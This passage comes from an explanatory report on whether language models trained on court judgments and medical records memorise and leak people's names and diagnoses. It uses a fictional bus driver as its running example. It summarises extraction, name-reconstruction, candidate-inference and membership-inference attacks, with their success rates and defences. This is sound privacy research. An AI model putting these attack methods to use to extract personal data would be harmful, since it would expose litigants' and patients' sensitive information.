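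Companies that sell access to their models often do not disclose their training data, according to Hong and colleagues. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a commercial chatbot was trained on Venn's judgment, a news story about her case, or neither.

### Asking for removal

Under its *CourtListener.com Content Removal Policy*, last changed in July 2026, Free Law Project would generally stop search engines from listing the page with Venn's judgment if she asked. It deletes or redacts public documents only under a court order, and then usually replaces the names with initials or black boxes. The organisation regards publishing court documents as protected speech and says it has never lost a lawsuit over it.

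The first option is easy to get and helps if an employer looks up Venn's name in a search engine. It does much less to limit training use, because the judgment stays in the database that dataset makers download from. The second option would work for future downloads, but she would first have to persuade a judge.

Pile of Law accepts removal requests through Hugging Face, the platform that hosts the dataset, but asks people to get the document changed at its source first, and then copies the change. For a CourtListener opinion, that again means a court order. If the source refuses, Pile of Law will consider especially harmful material case by case, which may be the best chance for someone like Venn.

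People described in The Pile have no way to have their data removed. Biderman and colleagues say that nobody notified these people, that they cannot withdraw consent, and that EleutherAI does not plan to update the collection. Asked whether the data could identify individuals, they answered "Not applicable", even though the collection includes millions of court opinions that name the parties. They expected the collection to contain sensitive data, a category that included health, but did not know how much. They added that everything in the collection was already widely available online. Copyright owners have had more success. Kandpal and colleagues report that copyright notices have forced takedowns of datasets such as The Pile.

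Hong and colleagues explain that California residents can ask a business to delete their personal information, but the state's definition excludes information lawfully available from government records. That exclusion seems to cover published judgments. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has no such general exemption for public information.

People whose data is in web datasets can also be sent from one party to another when they ask for its removal. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, another collection of images and captions, and asked for them to be removed. One of the dataset's creators answered that the website hosting the images was responsible. That answer has at least some practical basis, because LAION-5B and CommonPool are distributed as lists of links and captions. If a website deletes an image, later users of the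 list can't download it, although the caption remains. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample of CommonPool in 2025, 21.4 percent of the links no longer worked. Court datasets, however, contain the full text, so deleting Venn's judgment from CourtListener would not remove it from copies that developers had already downloaded.

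## Why models memorise facts about individuals

Models retain very little of most documents, so a model trained on the judgment about Orla Venn, the fictional bus driver with epilepsy, may be unable to reveal her epilepsy. But training pushes models to keep some unusual facts, and court judgments contain many unusual facts about named people.

### How training stores a rare fact

Each adjustment during training reduces a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 1 bit for a token with a probability of one half and about 10 bits for a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

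Suppose a model in training reaches a judge's statement that "Ms Venn has had epilepsy since 2014 and takes valproate for it." The model can already predict most of the words well, because many other sentences have the same grammar. But it might give "epilepsy" a probability of only about 1 in 1,000, which is a loss of 10 bits. Learning general patterns can reduce that loss a little, but nothing else in the corpus shows whether Ms Venn has epilepsy, so the model can remove the rest only by storing the link between this passage and this word in its parameters. One encounter usually changes the parameters only slightly, and training on later text can undo the change. If the fact comes up again, the changes add up.

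In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model can store by training on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would have about 0.002 bits per token, far too little to store its corpus. But a diagnosis that takes 10 bits to store would use almost none of the model's capacity. On real text, the models stored specific details until they ran out of room, then relied more on general patterns. Documents with rare words stayed memorised even in a corpus without duplicates, so a judgment containing an uncommon surname and the name of a drug could be memorised too.

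### Why accuracy can require memorisation

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a program may need to memorise some of its training data to be accurate. The argument concerns classification, in which a program assigns a label to each example, such as the species of a bird in a photograph. Real data contain a few common groups and many rare ones, the "long tail". In any training set, some groups will have just one example. A few of these groups are common enough that another member will probably turn up later, and remembering the label will help the program classify it. The others are so rare that no other member will turn up. A program cannot tell from one example which kind of group it comes from, so it does best by remembering the labels of all these single examples.

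Feldman measures the memorisation of a label by comparing training with and without the example:

memorisation of example i = Pr(correct on i after training with i) − Pr(correct on i after training without i)

Failing to memorise has a cost, which the main theorem bounds from below:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the program gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of the groups that appear exactly once in the training data. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 groups, of which the most common is twice as frequent as the second, three times as frequent as the third, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only ones from their groups. With ten labels, the best program has an error rate of about 15 percent, and a program that doesn't fit the training data well has an error rate about 7 percentage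 points higher.

Venn's epilepsy looks like one of these one-off examples. A model could not infer it from text about other drivers, so a model that reliably gets it right must have memorised it. Back pain would be a weaker example, because a model could guess it for almost any worker who fell. Storing Venn's diagnosis improves later predictions only if more text about her appears, and for most litigants none does. But a single judgment doesn't show whether it will be forgotten or discussed by courts for decades.

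The theorem was proved for labels, not sentences, so applying it to court text is an inference. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments closer to text, in which some memorisation was unavoidable even when a model had learned a language as well as possible. That finding depended on how memorisation was measured. A measure based on whether the model could reproduce a string showed no memorisation in one test language and almost total memorisation in another.

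### How many tries a leak takes

Because the probabilities of the tokens multiply, a modest drop in each makes a whole sentence far less likely. The judge's sentence about Venn has 12 words. If each word is one token, and someone prompts the model with the text that comes before the sentence, the numbers look like this:

| Probability of each token | Chance of the whole sentence in one try | Average number of tries needed | Tries for a 95 percent chance of success |
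|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28 percent | 3.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 percent | 72 | 215 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 percent | 4,096 | about 12,300 |
| 0.3 | 0.00005 percent | about 1.9 million | about 5.6 million |

The last column is calculated from the chance of at least one success in n tries, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success in one try. When each token has a probability of 0.9, about 4 tries are usually enough to produce the sentence. At 0.3, producing it would take a lot of time and money.

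Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, used this formula to show that the usual test for leaks understates them. That test prompts the model once and always takes the most probable token. In one example, the true token ranked second at a single position, so the test chose the wrong token and the rest of the answer went wrong. With random sampling, the same model would produce the true passage 16.2 percent of the time.

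Extra tries help an attacker less if they cannot recognise the right answer. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can often check a phone or card number by other means. A stranger usually cannot check a diagnosis, and would have to ask the model many times to see whether one condition keeps coming up.

A model can also memorise text that it would not reproduce in any realistic number of tries. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*. They compared its passages with those of a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. About 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* lay in passages to which the model assigned a higher probability than to anything in the newer book, which they count as evidence of memorisation. The model would be likely to reproduce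 only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 tries.

### Repetition, model size and prompt length

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) made the standard measurements of memorisation in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They prompted models trained on The Pile with the start of a training passage and counted a success if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

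Models completed more passages when the passages appeared more often in the corpus, when the model was larger and when the prompt was longer. A tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the success rate. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33 percent of the passages when given 50 tokens of prompt and 65 percent when given 450. These rates are far higher than those for ordinary text because the researchers oversampled repeated passages. Using a random sample, they estimated that this model could reproduce at least 1 percent of The Pile.

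Most of these completions came from memorisation rather than good guessing. A model trained on The Pile completed 40 percent of the passages, while a similarly sized model that had not trained on it completed about 6 percent.

The same paper contains evidence that the rates depend heavily on the model. T5 models, which are trained to fill in gaps in text, memorised 3.5 percent of sequences repeated 100 times, compared with 53.6 percent for a similar-sized model trained on The Pile. The OPT models were trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with The Pile. Even an OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorised less of The Pile than the smallest model in the main experiment, which had 125 million.

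Later studies mostly confirm the direction of these effects but show that none of them is a fixed law:

- Size: *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) again found that larger models memorise a larger share of their corpus. A bigger corpus lowered the share but not the absolute number of memorised sequences.
- Prompt length: Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2026), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned small models on medical texts in four languages. Longer prompts generally extracted more, but in English extraction levelled off early and then fell.
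- Repetition: The developers of *Apertus* (2025), a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, planted book passages up to 128 times and found no verbatim memorisation of them.

The developers of Apertus got this result by leaving some tokens out of the training penalty. The same tokens are skipped each time a passage appears, so the model does not learn to complete it exactly. That would probably stop a model from reciting Venn's judgment, but it may not stop it from learning her diagnosis. If an appeal judgment stated the diagnosis in different words, the skipped tokens could fall elsewhere, and the model could still learn it.

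### Text that appears once in a very large corpus

Most judgments probably appear only a few times among trillions of tokens, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that the models they studied rarely memorise text inserted just once. *Hubble* found that models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised planted texts less than models trained on 100 billion, even though the texts appeared the same number of times in both corpora. The risk depended on how common a text was relative to the rest of the corpus, an effect the paper calls dilution. Dilution would make a typical judgment less likely to be memorised by a general-purpose model than by one trained mainly on law.

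Results from membership inference are similar. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest such attacks on models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attack worked, but it scored below 0.7 in practical settings. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

Whether a model memorises a text may also depend on when the text appears in training, but the evidence conflicts. In *Hubble*, models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training and retained more of those that appeared in the last quarter. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), which examined the Pythia models, found that much of the memorisation happened early. The Apertus developers also saw signs that their models retained earlier passages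 better. Placing court records early in training is therefore not a reliable way to protect the people in them.

A low average rate of memorisation can also hide exceptions. Mishra and colleagues found that their models barely memorised most texts, but 5 to 8 percent of the English and Italian ones showed measurable memorisation. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that a model can store a complex passage after seeing it only once, but reproduce it only after someone makes small changes to the model's parameters. A test that only prompts the model would miss this, which matters when anyone can download the parameters.

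### Repeating a sentence and linking a name to a condition

All of these rates measure whether a model can continue a text, not whether it can answer a question about a person. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) was the first paper to separate the two. Under its definitions, a model has memorised a detail if a passage from its training data prompts it to produce that detail. It can associate the detail with a person if someone who has never seen the training data can get it with a prompt, usually one containing the person's name.

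*Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* tested 3,238 email addresses from the Enron emails in The Pile. Given the 200 tokens that came before an address, a model with 2.7 billion parameters produced 8.8 percent of the addresses correctly. When asked in plain words for a named person's address, it got only one right. A prompt imitating the header of a forwarded email produced 1.24 percent correctly. The same prompt worked for only 0.19 percent of addresses that were not in the training corpus, so some of the successes came from training rather than guessing.

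Huang and colleagues add that the 8.8 percent is a poor measure of the risk from a deliberate attack on public data, because anyone who has the preceding 200 tokens can read the rest in the source. Anyone who can quote Venn's judgment up to the words "has had" already has the judgment. An employer who knows only her name can extract the information only if the model associates it with her name. A model that has memorised the passage without that association can still expose her, but only if it happens to produce the passage unprompted or in response to a prompt that starts with similar words.

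Good tests of whether a model links a name to a fact use invented people. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), each training document about a person is a newly worded biography with its facts in random order. The researchers then prompt the model with the person's name and the start of a fact, such as their place of birth, and check its top prediction. A similar test for court records could give invented litigants random diagnoses. The model could then get a diagnosis right only by chance or by having learned it, not by inferring it from other details.

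*Hubble* suggests that models can learn to link personal details to a name, though this is harder than completing a memorised passage. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, filled in personal details almost perfectly when a biography appeared 16 times in its training data and the prompt contained all the text before the detail. When the prompt contained only the name, accuracy fell sharply, and it was generally worse for details that came later in the biography. Court opinions are much longer than these biographies, and a diagnosis may come pages after the party's full name.

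*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models answered factual questions more accurately about people and things that appeared more often in the corpus. Accuracy also rose, though less, when the form of the name used in the question was more common in the corpus. A judgment may refer to Orla Venn as "Ms Venn", "the plaintiff" and "she", which gives a model fewer chances to connect the diagnosis with her full name.

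### Repetition and standard phrasing in court text

A judgment may use a party's name dozens of times, so the name can be repeated many times in a corpus that contains the judgment only once. Carlini found that many of the personal details extracted from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from only one document, but most of these documents contained the detail several times. In tests on court judgments, leakage of names rose roughly linearly with the number of times they appeared. Extending this result to diagnoses is an inference. A benefits decision may mention a condition on every page, whereas the judgment in Venn's case mentions her condition once.

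An appeal judgment repeats the facts of the original case, often in different words. In *Hubble*, a model trained on reworded biographies could still supply the details. When the biographies were repeated many times, the larger model was better at recalling details from the name alone if it had been trained on reworded versions rather than exact copies. Removing duplicates reduces memorisation, but it would not catch a reworded appeal judgment. The *Hubble* experiment used invented people, and nobody appears to have repeated it with real judgments and their appeals.

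*Hubble* also includes the nearest test on court text in pretraining. The researchers planted the opening sentences of European Court of Human Rights cases, which describe the person bringing the case. Accuracy was again near-perfect at 16 copies, but only when they gave the model the preceding text. They could not test the model with the person's name alone because the cases did not label details consistently enough. If the number of copies needed grew in strict proportion to the training data, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion. Very few judgments appear that often, although larger models need fewer copies.

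Standard phrasing is the least tested feature. Judges introduce medical facts with set phrases such as "the plaintiff suffers from", so an attacker can write a realistic prompt without having the judgment. Huang and colleagues had success with a prompt that used an email header, which suggests that realistic phrasing would help. But the same phrase comes before thousands of other people's diagnoses, so the model may complete it with a common condition.

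Set phrases also make it more likely that a test will mistake ordinary prediction for memorisation. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a model completed some passages word for word even though the researchers had removed every exact copy from its training data. Cooper and colleagues attribute such findings partly to near-copies left in the corpus, but they also show that short matches can be misleading. On Wikipedia text, a model reproduced 7.5 percent of ten-token endings from its training data and about 1.8 percent of endings from articles written after its training cutoff. Roughly a quarter of the apparent leaks therefore needed no memorisation. A diagnosis is usually shorter than ten tokens, so a test on court judgments needs a comparison group of similar cases decided after the model's training cutoff.

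## Extraction experiments on models trained on court judgments

The most direct evidence on whether models leak details from court cases comes from a 2023 experiment by Lukas and colleagues. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 separately on European Court of Human Rights cases, e-mails from the energy company Enron, and Yelp reviews of health care providers such as dentists and psychologists. They then attacked each model and counted the people's names they extracted, but did not test for diagnoses.

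The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against European governments, and its case reports set out the facts in numbered paragraphs. The researchers made each paragraph a separate record, which gave them 118,161 records averaging 88 tokens. About 24 percent of the records contained a person's name, and there were 16,133 different names. Most names appeared only once or twice, but a few appeared often enough to raise the average to 4.7.

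### How the attacks worked

In the extraction game, the attacker can query the model and knows how many different names the training data contains, but has none of the text. The attacker must submit a list of names no longer than that number. Lukas and colleagues had the model generate 256 tokens from each of 15,000 empty prompts, about 4 million tokens in all. They ran a name-tagging program over the output and compared the names it found with those in the training data.

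In the reconstruction game, the attacker gets a training passage with its identifiers blanked out and has to supply one of them. GPT-2 predicts text only from left to right, so an older attack had it continue from the words before the blank. Lukas and colleagues also used the words after the blank. They filled any other blanks with plausible words from a second, public model and had GPT-2 generate 64 possible continuations. They then tried each name from these continuations in the passage and kept the one that made the whole passage most probable. On court text, this raised the attack's success rate against GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, from 5.8 to 18.3 percent.

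Candidate inference works the same way, except that the attacker starts with a list of names that includes the right one. The attacker therefore skips the hardest step, generating the right name, which the reconstruction attack often failed to do.

The researchers also excluded what GPT-2 could produce without fine-tuning. They had the original model generate 13 million tokens and dropped every name in that output from the extraction results. In the other two attacks, they dropped every case that the original model got right. This removes famous people and blanks that the surrounding text gives away, such as an e-mail that greets someone and then mentions the website johndoe.com. It can also hide real leaks. If a private document disclosed that Barack Obama had Alzheimer's disease, the test would not count the leak, because the original model could already produce his name.

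### Results for court text

The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large on court cases, with no defence and with two defences, differential privacy and scrubbing. Differential privacy, here with epsilon set to 8, limits how much any single record can change the trained model. Scrubbing replaced every detected identifier with a blank before training.

| | No defence | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
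|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: percent of generated names that were real (precision) | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Extraction: percent of real names generated (recall) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction: percent correct | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing among 100 candidates: percent correct | 70 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Membership inference score (0.5 is guessing) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

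The undefended model chose correctly among 100 candidates 70 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for random guessing. With 500 candidates, it still got 51 percent right. Differential privacy cut these rates to 8 and 3.7 percent, still well above chance. Part of the reason may be that the guarantee applies to one record, which here was one numbered paragraph. A person named in thirty paragraphs of a judgment therefore gets much weaker protection than a person named in one.

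Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text of the same kind. A perplexity of 9 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. An increase from 9 to 14 adds about 0.6 bits per token, and an increase from 9 to 16 adds about 0.8. Some of this increase comes from losing the names. When the researchers masked the identifiers that the undefended model generated, its perplexity was also 14. A law firm that wants help with legal reasoning may not care whether its model can predict litigants' names, so for that purpose the figures probably overstate how much the defences degrade the model.

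Larger models generally leaked more. Extraction recall rose from 9 percent for the smallest GPT-2 to 13 percent for the medium one and 23 percent for GPT-2 Large. But GPT-2 XL, which is twice the size of GPT-2 Large, reconstructed only 13 percent of the court names, so size doesn't reliably predict leakage.

### Memorised names and good guesses

A correct name shows memorisation only if the model could not have inferred it. Controlling for what GPT-2 had learned before fine-tuning does not fully rule out inference, because fine-tuning also teaches general patterns. If a paragraph says the applicant was born in Kraków, the missing name is probably Polish. A model trained on thousands of such paragraphs could pick the one Polish name from a list without having memorised anything about the case.

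The model trained on the same cases with differential privacy chose the right name only 8 percent of the time, and membership inference failed to identify which records were in its training data. This suggests that most of the 70 percent accuracy came from memorisation, but the comparison is rough because the model with differential privacy also learned the general patterns less well.

*TRAP* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison. The researchers train a reference model in the same way on the other half of the data, and count only the extra probability that the first model assigns to a sensitive detail compared with the reference model. This cancels out anything a model could learn from either half, such as which names are Polish. Lukas and colleagues could have made this comparison, because they trained comparison models on a separate set of records as large as the training set, but they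 used those models only for membership inference.

Measuring each text's effect in this way can require too much computation for production models, according to *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026).

### Which names leaked

The model output names roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in the training data. Lukas and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on models trained from scratch, where repeating a whole passage increased its leakage more than proportionally. They could not explain the difference.

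If the judge in the case of Orla Venn, the fictional bus driver with epilepsy, wrote "Ms Venn" in thirty paragraphs, a model fine-tuned on the judgment would be about thirty times as likely to produce her name as if the judge had named her once and then written "the claimant". A court could therefore reduce this risk considerably without anonymising the judgment.

The undefended models leaked some names that had appeared only once, which the models trained with differential privacy never did. Apart from the most repeated names, different models leaked mostly different names. If one model doesn't produce Venn's name, that is little evidence that another model trained on the same judgments won't.

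### Why court text leaked more than reviews

| | Court cases | Enron e-mails | Health reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different names | 16,133 | 105,880 | 17,035 |
| Average appearances of each name | 4.7 | 11.7 | 5.4 |
| Extraction precision (percent) | 30 | 35 | 14 |
| Extraction recall (percent) | 23 | 7 | 14 |
| Reconstruction (percent correct) | 18 | 13 | 1.7 |
| Choosing among 100 candidates (percent correct) | 70 | 50 | 28 |

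These figures are again for undefended GPT-2 Large. Court cases leaked more than reviews on every measure. Average repetition can't explain the gap, because the average name appeared slightly more often in the reviews. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the cause is the structure of the text, since court cases and e-mails repeatedly mention names in similar sentences, while reviewers write more freely.

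The kind of name probably matters too. Most names in the judgments were full names, whereas reviewers usually gave a first name or a doctor's surname. "Dr Lee was wonderful" could describe thousands of dentists, so the words around the blank give a model little to connect to one person. A paragraph in a judgment usually includes a place, a date and an event specific to one case.

The reviews leaked less than the court cases, even though they contained detailed accounts of illness, including relatives' diseases with times and places. Leakage seems to depend more on how regular the writing is than on how sensitive it is. Disability and compensation decisions are highly regular, so where they print names, they may leak them at least as readily as human rights cases do. Nobody appears to have tested this.

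### What an attacker learns from 100 names

If an attacker gets a model fine-tuned on court judgments to generate 100 different names at 30 percent precision, about 30 of them belong to people in the training data, but the output doesn't show which ones. The attacker can improve the odds by keeping only the names that come up most readily. In the experiment, precision was about 50 percent after 500,000 tokens and fell to 30 percent by 4 million.

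If Venn is on the list, the attacker has some reason to believe that she appears in a judgment. She might be the claimant, but she might equally be the judge, a lawyer or a witness, so the attacker doesn't know whether she is ill.

The model might well write that Ms Venn has diabetes, but the diagnosis would probably be invented. Lukas and colleagues found that text generated from an empty prompt contained real names but showed almost no sign of memorisation. Nobody has measured how often a real name appears with the right condition. If 30 of 100 generated names were real and one in ten of those appeared with the right condition, the output would contain three true health facts, and the attacker would have to find them among many more false ones.

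The obvious way to check a model's output is to read the judgments. This is easy for this court because its public database, HUDOC, gives real names, as *LeCoPCR* (Santosh, Olguín Nolasco and Grabmair, 2025) points out. But anyone who reads the judgment learns the health fact from the court, and the model has only supplied a list of people to look up. Such a list would be more useful where files are hard to search.

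A name alone can reveal health information if every document in the corpus concerns illness, as in a collection of notes about cancer patients. It would reveal less in compensation decisions, where some of the names would belong to doctors and officials.

The other two attacks threaten health information more directly, because the attacker starts with the medical fact and lacks only the name. Many agencies publish decisions with the names removed and keep the originals. If the Ontario workplace tribunal fine-tuned a model on its originals, anyone could take a published decision about a driver with epilepsy and ask the model for the missing name. The experiment tested almost exactly this situation. The gap between 18 and 70 percent shows that an attacker would have much better odds with a list of the depot's drivers. An agency in this position should train on the published versions.

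### Limits of the experiment

The results for scrubbing look better than they are, because the researchers used the same tagging software to scrub the training data and to score the leaks. Any name the software missed stayed in the training data, and the software would probably miss it again in the model's output, so the leak would not be counted. Lukas and colleagues cite tests in which a tagger found 84 to 93 percent of identifiers when trained on hand-labelled examples, and 77 percent without such training. They conclude that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leaks, although their table shows zero leaks after scrubbing.

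Scrubbing also left the medical facts in the text, because the software looked for 21 kinds of detail, including names, dates, places and organisations, but not illnesses. The sentence about Venn would have become "Ms [blank] has had epilepsy since [blank] and takes valproate for it." Membership inference still scored 0.82 against the scrubbed model, so the model had memorised a good deal of the remaining text. That score does not show whether someone could identify Venn from that text.

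The models were small even in 2023, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. They were also trained differently from a chatbot, going over about 10 million tokens of court records repeatedly until their predictions stopped improving. A large general-purpose model trains on trillions of tokens, and the same judgments would be a tiny fraction of them. The 23 percent figure is therefore a reasonable warning for a company that fine-tunes its own model on case files, but it is little evidence about ChatGPT.

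The experiment understates leakage in some respects. It counted only exact matches, so "J. Doe" did not count as a leak of "John Doe". The researchers also did not try attacks that aim to extract a few names with near certainty.

### Newer models on the same court's cases

Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025), in *PATCH*, repeated the extraction attack on the same court's cases with newer models. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, as well as three sizes of GPT-2. They looked for names, locations, and national or religious groups, and excluded anything the models produced before fine-tuning.

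Without defences, 39 to 61 percent of the details that the models generated were real, and the models revealed 3 to 11 percent of all the details in the training data. Llama had the highest precision. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they mix several kinds of detail and come from fewer queries. But they do show that GPT-2 isn't the only model that leaks, and that an attacker could put more trust in the output of a newer model. They don't help answer the question about guessing, because the researchers used the original model as their only comparison.

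In this study, differential privacy at epsilon 8 cut the share of details revealed to below 6 percent in every model, but it raised perplexity to between 1.5 and 7.9 times its original level, compared with about 1.6 times for GPT-2 Large in the earlier study. The size of the increase seems to depend heavily on the model and on how the developer trains it.

Hughes and colleagues also tried disabling the internal connections that the models used to produce these details. Combining this with differential privacy reduced the share of details that GPT-2 Large leaked to about 1 percent, but about 80 percent of the details it still produced were real. This exposes far fewer of the people in the judgments, but gives an attacker much more reason to believe the details the model produces about those who are still exposed.

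*DMRL* (2025) reports results for Lukas and colleagues' reconstruction attack on the same cases. The figures are almost identical to the original ones, including 18.25 percent for GPT-2 Large. This supports the original measurement, but it has the same weaknesses because the attack and data are the same.

### Tests of released models on court cases

Those studies all fine-tuned a model on court cases before attacking it. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) instead tested already trained models in *aiXamine*, a suite of safety tests. They asked each model to continue 600 passages from the European Court of Human Rights, of which 200 were missing a name, 200 a date and 200 a location. Another model judged whether the answer disclosed the missing detail.

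OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 8.5 percent of the names, 5.5 percent of the dates and 26 percent of the locations. xAI's Grok 3 disclosed the highest share of names, 17 percent, and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters disclosed the lowest, 3.5 percent.

These numbers are a poor measure of memorisation, because the judge counted partial matches as disclosures and the test had no comparison group of cases that the models could not have trained on. Locations had by far the highest rates, but they are also easy to guess. Someone who complains about the Hungarian police probably lives in Hungary, and Budapest is a sensible guess. Memorisation and guessing could each explain the smallest model's low rates, because small models memorise less and also guess less well.

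The scoring also has a problem. According to aiXamine's website, the judge checks each answer against the true detail. But the paper's categories are an exact match, a partial match and a refusal, so it is unclear how a confident wrong name would be scored. Deniz and colleagues present a low score as a sign of data leakage, but it would be safer to read it as a sign that the model will fill in blanks about people.

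Two other studies of court text show how to check for memorisation, although neither looked at personal details. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, tested models on 5,314 questions from US opinions, in which they had to choose the ruling a judge was citing from five options. Arvin then had a model replace the case names and citations with invented ones and ran the questions again. GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 88 percent of the answers stayed the same. Models that had relied on memorised case names should have done much worse, so the correct answers mostly came from understanding the passage. The models may still have memorised the names, since the questions did not test whether they could recall them.

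*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) tests for memorisation by comparing how accurately models classify court decisions, including French and Dutch ones, from up to 2023 and from 2025 onwards. A model cannot have memorised decisions published after its training ended. Every model did slightly worse on the newer decisions, by 0.3 to 3 percentage points. If memorisation caused this gap, it would be larger for models that could have trained only on the older decisions, but it was not. A small change in the decisions themselves is a more likely cause.

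The same method would greatly improve the test in aiXamine. If a model correctly filled in names much more often for judgments from before its training cutoff than for later ones, the difference would be a fair estimate of memorisation. To test for memorised health facts, a tester could blank out the diagnosis instead of the name.

### Models trained for legal work

No published study appears to have attacked a released model built specifically for lawyers. The closest is Furukawa and Oprea's *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026). They object that court cases and the Enron e-mails are public, so a model may have trained on them before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might then only make it easier to extract what the model had already learned.

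To avoid this, Furukawa and Oprea used invented people. They took legal and medical questions from Reddit and gave each questioner a made-up name, birth date, e-mail address and city. A language model then added exchanges that used these details, such as a request to draft a court petition or an e-mail to a doctor. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the result, which is closer to how a company would train a legal assistant than training on raw judgments.

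Their attack deals with guessing directly. It scores each possible answer by how much the person's name raises its probability:

score = log Pr(answer | a prompt about the named person) − log Pr(answer | the same kind of prompt without the name)

For Venn, "back pain" would get a low score because the model gives it a high probability for anyone who fell at work. "Epilepsy" would get a high score only if the model gave it a higher probability for Venn than for people in general.

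On the medical data, an attacker who knew only a person's name and made 50 guesses found the right city for 15.7 percent of people and the right e-mail address for 15.9 percent. Both rates include some ordinary guessing, because many people live in a few large cities and e-mail addresses often contain the owner's name. The researchers had already left out New York and Los Angeles because the original model gave those cities as the answer for nearly everybody.

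Birth dates are much harder to guess, and the attacker found only 0.19 percent of them. Fifty random guesses at a date in the past seventy years would do about as well, so a name alone was essentially no help.

A diagnosis falls somewhere between a city and a birth date in how easy it is to guess. A few conditions are very common and many are rare, so a test would have to score the two groups separately. Furukawa and Oprea used symptoms and illnesses as clues rather than trying to recover them, and found that an attacker who knew a little about someone's medical or legal situation could recover the other details considerably more often. Someone who knows that Venn fell at work and sued her employer is therefore probably a greater threat to her privacy than a stranger who knows only her name.

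## Extraction experiments on models trained on medical records

The experiments on court judgments counted names, dates and places, so they don't show whether a model would also reveal a diagnosis. The closest evidence comes from models trained on medical records. Researchers have tested whether these models reveal patients' illnesses, and the more careful ones have also checked how often a model would name the right illness by guessing.

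### An early attempt with BERT

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model trained on hospital notes linked patients' names to their conditions. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records without the patients' names, so the researchers added invented names. They then trained BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks in a text instead of continuing it, on these notes and checked whether it linked each name to that patient's conditions.

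BERT did worse than a list that ranked conditions by how common they were in the records. Such a list is the same for every patient, so these tests gave no evidence that BERT had learned which patients had which illnesses. A separate attempt to make the model generate memorised text was inconclusive.

The researchers warned that stronger attacks might succeed, and the design of their experiment made a leak fairly unlikely. Names appeared in only 10.2 percent of the notes, so the model had few chances to connect a name with an illness. Models trained to fill in missing words also seem to memorise less than models trained to predict the next word, as the T5 results on repeated text suggest. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether current chatbots leak health information.

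### Fragments of hospital records

Newer models retain parts of individual records. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System with the identifying details left in. After training, the model's first suggestion was right for 54.8 percent of new patients, up from 48.6 percent.

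The researchers assumed that an attacker already has the opening of a patient's record. They gave the model that opening, let it continue, and compared the continuation with the real record. Across 10,000 outputs, they found 3,192 dates, ages, names and locations that also appeared in the patient's own record. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages and 901 were names. Many of the names probably don't belong to patients, since the researchers' example of a name is the doctor who signed a report.

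The tool used for this count searches for identifiers but not illnesses, so the researchers also read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the original records. They found 128 sensitive items.

| Kind of item | Number | What the items were |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying details that the tool had missed | 30 | 23 mentions of the patient's sex, 5 dates or ages, 2 locations |
| Highly sensitive diagnoses | 19 | Histories of drug, alcohol or other substance use |
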